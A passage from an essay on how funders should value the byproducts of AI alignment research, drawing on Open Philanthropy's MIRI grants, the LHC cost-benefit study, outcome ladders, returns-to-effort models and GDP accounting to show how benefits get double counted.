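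To judge the research, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent most of them to outside academics and to its own technical advisers, who included Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers compared the results, taken together, to one to three years of work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund, especially if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant.

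It then published its reasons for giving anything at all:

| Stated reason | What it concerns | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The research may be better than it looks | Main goal | |
| The research may improve, partly through a new machine learning agenda | Main goal | Partly the same hope as the line above |
| More researchers who think carefully about AI safety | Byproduct | |
| A wider range of approaches in the field | Byproduct | Comes from the same researchers |
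| Early work on explaining the alignment problem | Past | |
| Researchers and organisations that MIRI had already helped | Past | Evidence for future researcher supply |
| Further benefits that nobody can predict | Byproduct | May turn out to be more researchers or ideas |
| MIRI shares the funder's values and can use the money now | Neither | |
| Staff time spent on the review, and more expected later | Neither | |

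Only three of the nine lines are byproducts of the work the grant would pay for, and those three overlap. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's researchers partly because they were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety and might notice how those approaches could fail. If an estimate of a researcher's value already reflects the kind of work she does, a separate line for variety counts part of that value twice.

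The unpredictable benefits are inferred from MIRI's record of substantial early support for the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, two organisations that Open Philanthropy also funded. It is reasonable to expect a group with that record to do something else useful. But the next unexpected benefit may well be another group of trained people, which the list already counts as a separate benefit.

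Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of its early work on the alignment problem, which went back to at least 2001. A 2016 grant could not have caused that early work, so the work does not count among the grant's benefits. It could still be evidence of what MIRI would do next. Rewarding early work might also encourage other people to take up neglected problems, although that would be a benefit of the funder's policy more than of MIRI's research.

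The payment for staff time is easier to defend, because MIRI put far more work into the review than charities usually do. But it is a fee for a service, and Open Philanthropy said the staff time would not have justified the full amount.

The write-up also included a harmful byproduct. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of discussing the alignment problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid to be associated with it. So the public writing that earned MIRI credit for explaining the problem had also done some harm. An applicant listing the benefits of her own work would probably forget to include harm of this kind.

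None of the lines had a probability or a value. Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude. The amount was similar to what it expected to give fairly strong academic researchers. It said it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, but that MIRI's other positive effects contributed substantially to its overall value. The byproducts clearly affected the decision, but nobody can say whether they accounted for $100,000 of the grant or $400,000.

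The missing values also made the grant harder to review. Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years, and said it would probably need to see a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from the new agenda, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". Since it had never said how much impact it expected along other dimensions, almost any success might have met the last condition.

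### What the later grants added

The reassessment came early, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

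The increase came from a better opinion of the main goal and a change in the funder's own position, neither of which is a byproduct. Outsiders can see this because Open Philanthropy published its reasons both times. If it had published only the two totals, readers could have inferred only that MIRI had become more valuable.

The later write-ups were much less informative. When Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019, it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it used almost the same words in 2020 for a grant of $7.7 million. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the previous one would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted annual budget of about $7.3 million. Annual support had grown almost ninefold in four years, partly because MIRI had grown and partly because Open Philanthropy's share of the budget had risen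 from about a quarter.

A committee set the size of both grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that staff and outside advisers each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and the funder averaged their votes. Open Philanthropy called this an experiment that reflected its "high uncertainty about how to set the right grant amounts", and it ended the committee in 2022. Averaging makes a decision depend less on one person's quirks, but it also hides the reasons. One member might have voted for MIRI because of logical induction and another because of the people it trained, but the average wouldn't show either reason. MIRI has since written that a large part of its research failed. Readers can't work out from the write-ups how much of the $14.6 million in these four grants was for something other than that research.

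### Pricing the benefits of the Large Hadron Collider

Economists have gone much further with a physics project, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses this 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border to collide protons. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, but the discovery has no known practical use yet. In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) asked whether the machine would still be worth its cost to society between 1993 and 2025.

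They started from the people who benefit. For each group they estimated a gain in euros, then subtracted the costs and discounted everything at 3% a year:

net present value = sum over years of (benefits − costs) / (1.03)^t + value of knowledge for its own sake

Here t is the number of years from 2013, the base year.

| Group | Benefit | Method | € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Use of LHC papers | Cost of the time spent on later papers and citations | 0.3 |
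| Students and young researchers | Higher pay | Survey of the pay advantage | 5.5 |
| Suppliers and software users | Later profits, free software | Extra sales, money saved | 5.4 |
| General public | Visits, news, websites | Travel costs and value of time | 2.1 |
| Taxpayers | Knowing that the discoveries exist | Survey of willingness to pay | 3.2 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 16.4 |

Costs came to €13.5 billion, so the expected net benefit was €2.9 billion. Florio and colleagues varied 19 uncertain inputs in 10,000 simulations and found about a 90% probability that the benefits exceed the costs. Training and technological spillovers each account for about a third of the benefits.

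The training estimate covers about 36,800 young researchers. Former students who answered the survey thought their time at the LHC had raised their pay by an average of 9.3%. The economists added about 2.5 percentage points because some former students had moved into better-paid sectors, and applied the combined 11.8% to 40-year careers.

For suppliers, the analysis counts only the extra profit that firms later made by selling to other customers using what they had learned from CERN's orders. It leaves out the profit on the orders themselves, which is part of what CERN paid. An earlier version, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (2015), gives the total for suppliers and software users as €5.4 billion.

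Sorting benefits by recipient limits double counting. If a supplier hires a former LHC student at a higher salary, the raise counts as the student's benefit, and the firm's benefit is the profit left after paying it.

The economists had no market price for a physics paper, so they assumed that a paper by LHC scientists was worth what it cost to produce, mainly the scientists' salaries. The papers' value and the salaries then cancel out, so the €13.5 billion excludes the scientists' pay, and the €0.3 billion comes only from other people's use of the papers. The economists therefore didn't have to trace the pay of around 10,000 people, but their assumption also guarantees that the research breaks even, however good or bad it is.

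The same assumption would make a moonshot look far too cheap. Suppose $15 million of the invented agenda's $20 million pays researchers' salaries. If the analyst subtracts that amount because the researchers' papers are worth as much, only $5 million of cost remains, and the estimated cost of the main goal falls from $2 million to $500,000 per basis point.

Florio and colleagues set the value of all future applications of the LHC's discoveries to zero because they saw no way to measure it and assumed it could not be negative. Any such benefits would therefore be a bonus for later generations. The €3.2 billion from taxpayers is for the knowledge itself, apart from any use. To estimate it, they asked 1,027 university students in four countries what they would pay, and assumed that people without higher education would pay nothing. Without this €3.2 billion, the benefits would be €13.2 billion,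 slightly less than the costs.

### Shared costs and uncertain benefits

Herwig Schopper, who ran CERN for most of the 1980s, had serious doubts about the total. In *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), he pointed out that the LHC is hard to separate from the rest of the laboratory. It occupies a tunnel dug for an earlier collider and gets its protons from older accelerators that have their own research programmes. Florio and colleagues charged it with 10% of CERN's general overheads because they thought CERN would have paid most of them anyway. Schopper noted that a share of 75% would add several billion euros to the cost. The economists themselves found that the net benefit stays positive up to about that share. Schopper considered the uncertainty about as large as the net benefit.

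An estimate of the difference the LHC made should leave out costs that CERN would have paid anyway. It should also leave out benefits that would have occurred anyway, but the economists credited the LHC with much larger shares of the benefits: 85% of CERN's young researchers from 2008 onwards and 80% of its visitors. If CERN would have kept most of its administrators without the LHC, it would probably also have kept training some of those researchers on other machines. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on a proposed successor, describes a more consistent approach, in which economists compared both costs and benefits with a single alternative where CERN runs the LHC to the end of its life and then carries on with its existing accelerators.

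Alignment research has shared costs too. An agenda based in a university department may use the department's computers and students. An analyst who counts only the extra $20 million as the agenda's cost should not count students who would have graduated anyway as a benefit.

Some of the estimates for individual benefits are also weak. Offer and Lahav (2023), in *The Social Value of Dark Energy*, warn that CERN may attract people who would have earned more anyway, which would make some or all of the training benefit spurious. If slightly more than half of that €5.5 billion benefit were spurious, the collider's net benefit would disappear.

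The software estimate depends just as heavily on what people would otherwise have done. GEANT4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter, accounts for about €2.8 billion of the benefits, almost as much as the whole net benefit. For each organisation that uses GEANT4 but did not help write it, Florio and colleagues counted the full development cost, around €35 million by 2013, as money saved. That is reasonable if each organisation would otherwise have written its own version, but the saving is much smaller if they would have shared one.

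Schopper still thought the separate results were very useful, particularly those on education and technology transfer, but he worried that busy decision-makers would look only at the final figure. On this view, a funder should publish the estimate for each benefit and treat the total with caution. It is unclear how much the separate estimates or the total influence decisions at present. France requires a socio-economic evaluation for public investments above €20 million, and 13 research investments went through one in 2023. But NASA's chief economist told Offer and Lahav that he had "never once" seen the agency use cost-benefit analysis as an important argument.

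### What carries over to alignment research

The analyst can use some of the same methods. Salaries are part of what the grant pays for, so she should leave them out of the benefits, as the economists did with suppliers' profits on CERN's orders. She can also check her value for the tool against the money it saves. Suppose five other groups would each have spent $200,000 writing something similar. The tool saves them $1 million, which would buy 0.5 bp at the invented agenda's price of $2 million per basis point. If they would have written one version together, the saving is $200,000, or 0.1 bp. Her estimate of 2 bp could still be right, but she would have to explain what the tool makes possible that the other groups would not have funded.

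The pay estimate transfers badly. Wages and profits are already in euros because somebody paid them. Nobody pays a researcher by the basis point, and a higher salary does not mean that the world is safer. Suppose the agenda's 20 trainees would otherwise earn $100,000 a year each, and that the training raises their pay as much as the LHC's does. Over 40 years the gain is

20 × $100,000 × 11.8% × 40 ≈ $9.4 million

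or a little under $5 million if discounting halves it, as it roughly did for the LHC. That is almost a quarter of the agenda's budget, and it would be the same if every trainee went into finance. The LHC estimate even rises when people leave research for better-paid work. For an alignment funder, a trainee who leaves is usually a loss, and one who goes on to make AI systems more powerful without making them safer could increase the risk.

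Even if market wages were a good guide, the analyst could not separate these benefits by who receives them, as she could with a student's raise and a supplier's profit. The tool, the concept and the trained researchers are all supposed to help everyone whom a catastrophe would harm, and they may do so by preventing the same catastrophe. For example, the researchers might use the tool to test the concept and find a dangerous flaw in a system. If the analyst listed all three as separate benefits, she would then count one reduction in risk three times, so she needs another way to check for such overlaps before adding the benefits together.

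Setting future discoveries to zero would be even worse. For the LHC, this removes a benefit that nobody can estimate, and the remaining benefits still cover the cost, but for a moonshot it would remove the main goal. The funder would be judging the invented agenda as an expensive training programme that also produces software, with at most the 5 bp from its byproducts, at $4 million per basis point.

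Listing each byproduct on its own line is still useful as a record. The analyst can note beside each one how likely it is, who would use it and what they would do without it, so that others can check her estimates later. But she has valued each byproduct alone. If the programme produces more than one, or produces them on the way to a finished proof, she needs to estimate how much all of these results together reduce the risk.

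## Valuing every outcome by its effect on final risk

She can do this by listing every way the programme could turn out, defining the outcomes so that only one can happen, and estimating how much each would change catastrophe risk compared with a world without the grant. She doesn't need to count byproducts separately, because if an outcome includes a useful tool, the estimate for that outcome already includes the tool's effect on risk.

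### The outcome ladder

A list of this kind, running from harm to full success, is an outcome ladder. The analyst's ladder for the invented agenda has six rows:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 2% | 500 bp | 10 bp |
| A restricted version works | 8% | 25 bp | 2 bp |
| Tools, concepts and people only | 40% | 3 bp | 1.2 bp |
| A clear negative result | 15% | 2 bp | 0.3 bp |
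| Nothing usable | 33% | 0 bp | 0 bp |
| Harm | 2% | −50 bp | −1 bp |
| Total | 100% | | 12.5 bp |

The restricted version is a weaker form of the main goal, such as a safety proof that covers only narrow AI systems. She estimates 3 bp for the tool, the concept and the researchers together, less than the 5 bp she got by valuing them one at a time. The 2 bp for a negative result depends on other people changing their plans because of it. Harm could mean that a developer mistakes a flawed proof for a guarantee and deploys a dangerous system.

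At 12.5 bp the programme costs $1.6 million per basis point. The harm row alone puts it over the funder's limit of $1.5 million.

The ladder prevents one kind of double counting. If the programme succeeds, it will also have written the tool and trained the researchers, and these may be why it succeeded. The 500 bp is the whole difference in final risk between a world with the successful programme and a world without it, so it already includes their value. The analyst's original column would have counted that value again, making a success worth 505 bp.

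That mistake threw her estimate off by only 0.1 bp on average, because success is so unlikely. A bigger problem was that she treated the byproducts in the column as certain. On the ladder, the row for tools, concepts and people contributes 1.2 bp instead of 5. The ladder also adds 2 bp for the restricted version and 0.3 bp for the negative result, and subtracts 1 bp for harm, all of which the column left out.

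Exclusive rows also make it harder to pad a proposal. Suppose the applicant adds a row for an influential textbook, with a 10% chance and a value of 1 bp. The probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the 10% has to come from other rows. Taking it from "nothing usable" raises the total by 0.1 bp, while taking it from the tools row lowers the total by 0.2 bp.

Some endings fit two rows. For example, a programme might produce a good tool and also establish that its main idea cannot work. Putting the same ending in both rows would push the probabilities above 100%, so the analyst needs either a rule, such as putting every ending in the highest row it qualifies for, or a separate row for the combination. If a quarter of the endings in the tools row also include a clear negative result, and the pair is worth 4 bp, that row splits into 30% at 3 bp and 10% at 4 bp, and the total rises to 12.6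 bp.

### How a tidy ladder can mislead

Each row covers many endings, and its value has to be their average. This is easy to get wrong when the endings differ greatly in value. Suppose seven out of eight restricted versions would be worth 5 bp and the eighth would be worth 165 bp. The average is 25 bp, but an analyst who pictures a typical restricted version will write down 5 bp.

The numbers are also guesses, and some of them matter far more than others:

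| Change to one entry | New total |
|---|---|
| Full success has a 1% chance, with "nothing usable" at 34% | 7.5 bp |
| A restricted version is worth 5 bp | 10.9 bp |
| Tools, concepts and people are worth 5 bp | 13.3 bp |
| Harm has a 4% chance, with "nothing usable" at 31% | 11.5 bp |
| Harm is as large as full success, at −500 bp | 3.5 bp |

The total depends mostly on the two extreme rows, where the analyst has the least evidence. She could interview users of similar tools to refine her 3 bp estimate, but this would barely change the total. The harm row deserves more attention than it usually gets. It is hard to explain why a programme that could remove 500 bp of risk by changing how companies build AI could add at most 50 bp by misleading them.

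For a rough comparison, the chance of backfiring reduced the value of Rethink Priorities' AI megaproject by about an eighth under its default assumptions. The same reduction would lower the invented agenda's 13.5 bp to 11.8 bp, not far from the ladder's total, but those defaults were guesses too.

### A published ladder with no values

Researchers have described stages of partial success in detail without saying how valuable each stage is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes AI systems that come with mathematical safety guarantees, the approach behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Such a system needs a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification. The paper sets out ordered stages of progress for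 each of these three components.

| Component | Levels | Lowest | Intermediate example | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | None | Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0–7 | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few easily formalised properties | A complete account of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
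| Verifier | 0–10 | No quantitative guarantee | Level 5: automated attacks that also use the AI's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The levels are ordered by how much safety each would provide if someone implemented it successfully. Dalrymple and colleagues give neither the chance of reaching a level nor the risk it would remove, so an analyst would have to estimate both.

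The values should be spaced unevenly. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, so the step from 7 to 8 could matter a great deal. The step from 9 to 10 may be worth almost nothing for a formal proof, because people don't have to understand the proof if they trust the program that checks it, and they can write such a program in a few hundred lines of code.

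The value of a level on one ladder also depends on the other two, because a proof about the AI is only as good as the world model behind it. Suppose a verifier proves that a system will behave safely for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system will then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.1%, this is about 37%. If better modelling cuts ε to 0.01%, it rises to about 90%, even though the verifier and its proof are no better. An analyst therefore cannot assign the verifier and the world model a fixed number of basis points each and add the two.

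The paper also lists more modest products that would not require a complicated specification, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a provable time limit or a remote kill switch. For an agenda of this kind, such products would belong in the row for restricted versions. Their value depends on which catastrophes the basis points cover. A safe DNA synthesizer could make an engineered pandemic less likely even if it did nothing to prevent AI takeover.

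### How the chance of success grows with effort

The analyst could add rows to make the ladder finer, or replace the steps with a curve that relates effort to the chance of success. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose essays on research priorities were published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out such a curve for problems of unknown difficulty. His examples include fusion power and writing down a concrete description of human values.

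He assumes that a problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than about a 30% chance of containing D.

The simplest way to express this is to treat every tenfold range between a lower limit x and an upper limit y as equally likely. The logarithm of D is then spread evenly between ln x and ln y. The chance that z is enough to solve the problem is the share of that interval lying below ln z:

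chance of success by z = (ln z − ln x) / (ln y − ln x) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction, so every doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success. If an alignment problem could take anything from $2 million to $20 billion to solve, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether it costs an extra $10 million or an extra $1 billion.

If researchers have already spent z without solving the problem, the analyst can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance that a further amount Δ will solve it is

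ln((z + Δ)/z) / ln(y/z)

This can serve as a check on the analyst's estimate for the invented agenda. If the field has already spent $200 million on the problem, the chance that another $20 million solves it is ln(1.1)/ln(100), or about 2.1%, close to the 2% she assumed. After $2 billion of unsuccessful work, the same $20 million would have about a 0.4% chance. Both figures assume that the problem can be solved, so she would have to halve them if she thought there was an even chance that it can't.

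The formula works poorly when people know more than it assumes. If part of the work is slow and predictable, success is impossible until someone has done it. If a slow but reliable method exists, the difficulty has an upper limit, and a large share of the probability is at that limit. Researchers may also be able to tell that they are far from a solution, in which case the next dollar has almost no chance of completing it.

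This curve is smooth only because nobody knows D, though the smoothness is easy to mistake for partial credit. Once D is known, the true curve is a single step, and a programme that stopped just short of that step solved nothing.

Even so, unsuccessful work can have value if other people continue it. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that several funders support and assumes that one funder's extra money does not change what the others spend. If the field will be spending R a year when it finds the solution, an extra dollar now brings the solution forward by 1/R years. With annual spending of $100 million, the invented agenda's $20 million would bring it forward by about ten weeks. His quick formula for the value of an extra dollar is

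p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of having a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For fusion he guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, current spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the resources spent so far. The result is about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

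In alignment, unlike fusion, saving ten weeks may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on when someone builds a dangerous system. The calculation also assumes that every dollar brings a solution closer by the same amount, but a programme that spent $20 million on a dead end may not have brought it closer at all. Such a programme could still help the next team mainly through its tools, concepts and people. The ten weeks are therefore another estimate of the value of these byproducts, and the analyst should not add them to the 3 bp.

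### Fields with many problems

Byproducts often help with problems other than the main goal. Cotton-Barratt extends his argument to whole fields and proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", under which, over a reasonable range, each doubling of the resources invested in a field brings about the same benefit.

He assumes that the difficulty of the field's problems spans several powers of ten, with roughly as many problems at each level, and that harder problems are on average no more valuable than easier ones. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, but each group brings the same benefit. In this case researchers deserve partial credit, because they have solved some of the problems even if they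 never reach the rest.

The order in which people choose problems makes little difference. Returns are roughly logarithmic whether researchers start with the easiest problems or with those that offer the most benefit per dollar. They diminish a little more slowly if researchers work on everything at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, an extra unit of effort would achieve half as much after 2,000 units as after 1,000. When researchers work on all 100 problems in parallel, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9, which is close to halving.

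The law also holds only if no single discovery is far more valuable than all the others. The invented agenda clearly fails this condition, since its main goal is worth 500 bp and its byproducts 3 bp. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem curve for such cases and suggests that a hybrid might be better still. The analyst could use the single-problem curve to estimate the 2% chance of full success, and the law of logarithmic returns to judge how much another set of tools and trained people would add to a field that already has many.

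### The same progress at different levels of risk

So far the ladder has assumed a catastrophe risk of 20% without the grant. People who work on AI safety disagree widely about that number, and the value of every row depends on it.

Suppose alignment research has to reach some quality T to prevent a catastrophe. Its actual quality is uncertain, with an average of m and a spread of s. If the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the familiar bell curve, then

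chance of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Taking their natural logarithm simplifies the equation to

ln(odds of survival) = (m − T)/s

A result that raises m by a fixed amount therefore always adds the same amount to the log odds, wherever T is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree about T can still agree on how much a result helps. They will disagree about how many basis points it removes. For a small improvement, the fall in risk is approximately

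r × (1 − r) × gain in log odds

where r is the current risk. The product r × (1 − r) is 0.25 at a risk of 50%, 0.16 at 20%, and only 0.0099 at either 1% or 99%. The same progress thus reduces risk most when the outcome is a toss-up and least when it is nearly settled.

Christiano illustrated this by comparing his own view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is much more pessimistic. He imagined a spectacular advance on a problem they both consider important, which might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The odds of survival would rise from 4 to 9 by Christiano's estimate, a factor of 2.25, and from 1/99 to 1/49 by Yudkowsky's, a factor of about 2.02. Both roughly double, a gain of about one bit if each doubling counts as one. But Christiano's estimate of the risk falls by 1,000 basis points and Yudkowsky's by 100.

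The invented agenda's full success, from a risk of 20% to one of 15%, is about half a bit. If every row of the ladder multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting risk, the totals are:

| Risk without the grant | Full success removes | Ladder total | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 bp | 0.7 bp | $27 million |
| 20% | 500 bp | 12.5 bp | $1.6 million |
| 50% | 862 bp | 21 bp | $0.9 million |
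| 99% | 41 bp | 1 bp | $20 million |

The starting risk greatly changes the estimated total value but has little effect on the share that comes from byproducts, because it raises or lowers the value of every outcome by a similar proportion. Full success provides about four fifths of the total in every line of the table. A funder needs to settle the starting risk when choosing between AI safety and another cause, but can mostly ignore it when deciding how much weight to give byproducts, as long as the assumption of equal factors is right. A pessimist might reject that assumption, for instance because he thinks the byproducts would be useless against the systems he fears.

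Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would leave it close to zero. Almost any project then looks pointless if judged by the basis points it adds to that chance, so he proposed judging projects by the bits they add to the log odds of survival. On his view, small gains are worth pursuing because they can accumulate and because they leave people better placed to use unexpected good news.

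In 2023 Karnofsky replied that humanity was probably not at the bottom of the curve. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. If he is right, modest improvements in research, safety standards or security noticeably reduce the risk now, even without a breakthrough. An analyst who counts in basis points would therefore value byproducts more under Karnofsky's view than under Yudkowsky's, though one who counts in bits could give the same tool the same score under both.

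Bits are useful for comparing results, but the analyst should not put them in the value column and average them. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second policy is better, since it gives a 0.55% chance overall. Yet its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so a funder who maximised average bits would choose the first. The analyst should convert each outcome into a change in risk before weighting it by its probability.

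### When partial progress needs other people's work

The logistic curve is smooth because nobody knows how good alignment research has to be. If the threshold were known, the curve would be a step, and the value of partial progress would depend on what everyone else contributes.

In one model of the problem, avoiding catastrophe requires a total of 100 points from technical research, AI developers' careful decisions about what to deploy, and coordination among those developers. Success in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. Suppose the invented agenda's restricted version would supply 5 points, and that reaching 100 removes 500 bp of risk. The restricted version is worth nothing if everyone else supplies 60 points, or if they supply 100. If they supply 97, it is worth the full 500 bp.

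The analyst does not know the others' total. If she considers every total from 0 to 100 equally likely, there is a 5% chance that it falls within the last 5 points, so the restricted version is worth

5% × 500 bp = 25 bp

which is the figure on her ladder. If she learned that the total will be somewhere between 90 and 100, the value would rise to 250 bp. If she learned that it cannot exceed 80, the value would fall to zero. A funder who knows the rest of the field well can therefore value partial results much more accurately than one who knows only the proposal.

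A result can also add points in more than one area. For example, a reliable way to read an AI system's intentions would be a technical advance and would also make deployment decisions easier. Both effects belong in the value of that result's row on the ladder.

Some byproducts reduce risk only in combination with other components. The systems that Dalrymple and colleagues describe need a world model, a specification and a verifier, so a failed agenda might leave an excellent verifier that nobody can use. Suppose there is a 30% chance that other groups will build an adequate world model and, if they do, a 40% chance that they will also produce an adequate specification. The verifier then has a 12% chance of becoming part of a complete system. If that system would remove 500 bp of risk that the world could not remove without this verifier, the verifier is worth 60 bp. If nobody else is working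 on the other components, even an excellent verifier is worth nothing.

### A unit for comparing different benefits

Measuring outcomes in basis points of takeover risk leaves out other benefits. For example, it would not count a concept from a failed alignment agenda that might help people govern advanced AI better once they have avoided a takeover. One adviser to AI safety donors measures such benefits on a broader scale, where 100 is the expected value of the future as things stand and 0 is its expected value if the Sun exploded now. Moving from 100 to 101 is a "1% future-improvement".

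Takeover risk converts into this unit easily if a takeover would leave a future worth nothing. Suppose the risk is 40%. Cutting it by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 60% to 61%, which makes the expected future 1/60, or about 1.7%, better. In general,

future-improvement = reduction in risk / (1 − current risk)

The assumption that takeover leaves nothing of value is questionable, and the adviser is unsure whether takeover would be better or worse than the Sun exploding.

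To compare donations, the adviser uses a rate of 1% future-improvement per $5 billion and expresses other opportunities as multiples of it. The $5 billion is arbitrary, but it puts many reasonable opportunities between 1 and 20, which are convenient numbers.

An illustrative calculation for AI safety nonprofits as a whole shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that in one year they cut takeover risk by 0.8 percentage points from a level of 40%, and also make futures without a takeover 0.6% better. The total is about

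0.8 × 1.67% + 0.6% ≈ 2%

At a cost of $1 billion, this is ten times the standard rate. But suppose that increasing the nonprofits' funding by 1%, or $10 million, would increase their impact by only 0.1%, because the best people and projects already have money. The extra $10 million would achieve 0.1% of 2%, or 0.002%, which is the standard rate. A new donor should use this lower rate, since the money already given will have its effect anyway.

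At a risk of 20%, the invented agenda's 12.5 bp (0.125 percentage points) is a future-improvement of about 0.16% for $20 million, or 39 times the standard rate. A project that cost $100 million per basis point, the lowest price in Zhang's range, would reach only about 0.6 times that rate. The adviser's own inputs are just as debatable, and the adviser has a separate formula for combining the uncertainties in them.

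The conversion can reverse comparisons between people who disagree about the level of risk. In Christiano's example, going from a risk of 20% to 10% is a future-improvement of 12.5%, because the chance of a good future rises from 80% to 90%. Going from 99% to 98% is an improvement of 100%, because that chance doubles. The optimist's gain is ten times the pessimist's in basis points, but one eighth of it in future-improvement. Because the two percentages have different baselines, neither donor can use the other's figure directly. A donor who uses one estimate of the current risk divides every reduction in takeover risk by the same number, so the ranking of agendas that affect only that risk stays the same. The estimate does affect the ranking when a byproduct also improves futures without a takeover. Making those futures 1% better is worth as much as removing 80 bp of takeover risk if the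 current risk is 20%, but only 1 bp if it is 99%.

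## When adding benefits counts the same value twice

In the analyst's ladder, the tool, the concept and the trained researchers are worth 3 bp together, 2 bp less than the sum of their separate values. The separate values overlap by that amount because more than one of the three could prevent the same disaster.

There are two sound ways to value a set of byproducts. The analyst can estimate how much the whole set would lower the risk. Or she can go through the byproducts one at a time and credit each with only what it adds to those she has already counted:

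value of all three = tool alone + what the concept adds to the tool + what the researchers add to the tool and the concept

If her estimates are consistent, both methods give the same total. She goes wrong when she values each byproduct as if the others did not exist and then adds the results.

### Flour, bread and fish

National statisticians face a similar problem when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Callen, in *Gross Domestic Product*, an explainer from the International Monetary Fund, uses bread as an example of a final product and flour as an intermediate input. Suppose a miller sells flour to a baker for $1, and the baker sells the bread for $3. Their sales total $4, but that counts the flour twice, because the price of the bread already includes it. Statisticians can avoid this by counting only the bread,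 or by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus the cost of its inputs. If the miller had no inputs to pay for, the miller added $1 and the baker added $2, which also gives $3.

Economists have applied the same principle to nature. *What are ecosystem services?* (Boyd and Banzhaf, 2007) proposes counting only the parts of nature that people directly enjoy, consume or use. For someone fishing in a lake, these include the fish but not the food web that supports them, because the value of the fish already includes the food web's contribution. The purity of the lake's water isn't counted separately for the angler either, but it is counted for a household that drinks the water. Similarly, GDP includes apples sold in shops but doesn't separately count apples used to make applesauce.

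If people use the analyst's concept only by running the tool, the tool's value already includes the concept's value, and adding both would count it twice. If another group also uses the concept to plan different experiments, the analyst should add the value of that use.

Boyd and Banzhaf stress that an intermediate product still has value when it is left out of the total. The United Nations standard for ecosystem accounting gives the example of seagrass meadows, where young fish grow up before boats catch them further out at sea. The value of the catch includes the meadow's contribution but doesn't show it separately, so the standard allows accountants to record the meadow as an intermediate service if it has a clear link to a final one. A funder could likewise list the concept beside the tool and note how it helped, without adding the concept's value to the total.

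The comparison with GDP works less well for the tool and the researchers, because each might independently prevent the same disaster, whereas flour and bread are stages in one chain. If a family needs one loaf and buys two, GDP includes both because the family paid for both. A funder who cares about final risk should count the benefit of preventing a disaster once, however many byproducts could have prevented it.

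### Three byproducts, six orders

To work out the overlap, the analyst also needs values for combinations. Suppose she estimates that any two of the byproducts would remove 2.5 bp:

| Byproducts available | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 2 bp |
| Concept only | 1 bp |
| Researchers only | 2 bp |
| Any two | 2.5 bp |
| All three | 3 bp |

One way to understand these figures is to divide the 3 bp according to which byproducts could remove each part of the risk:

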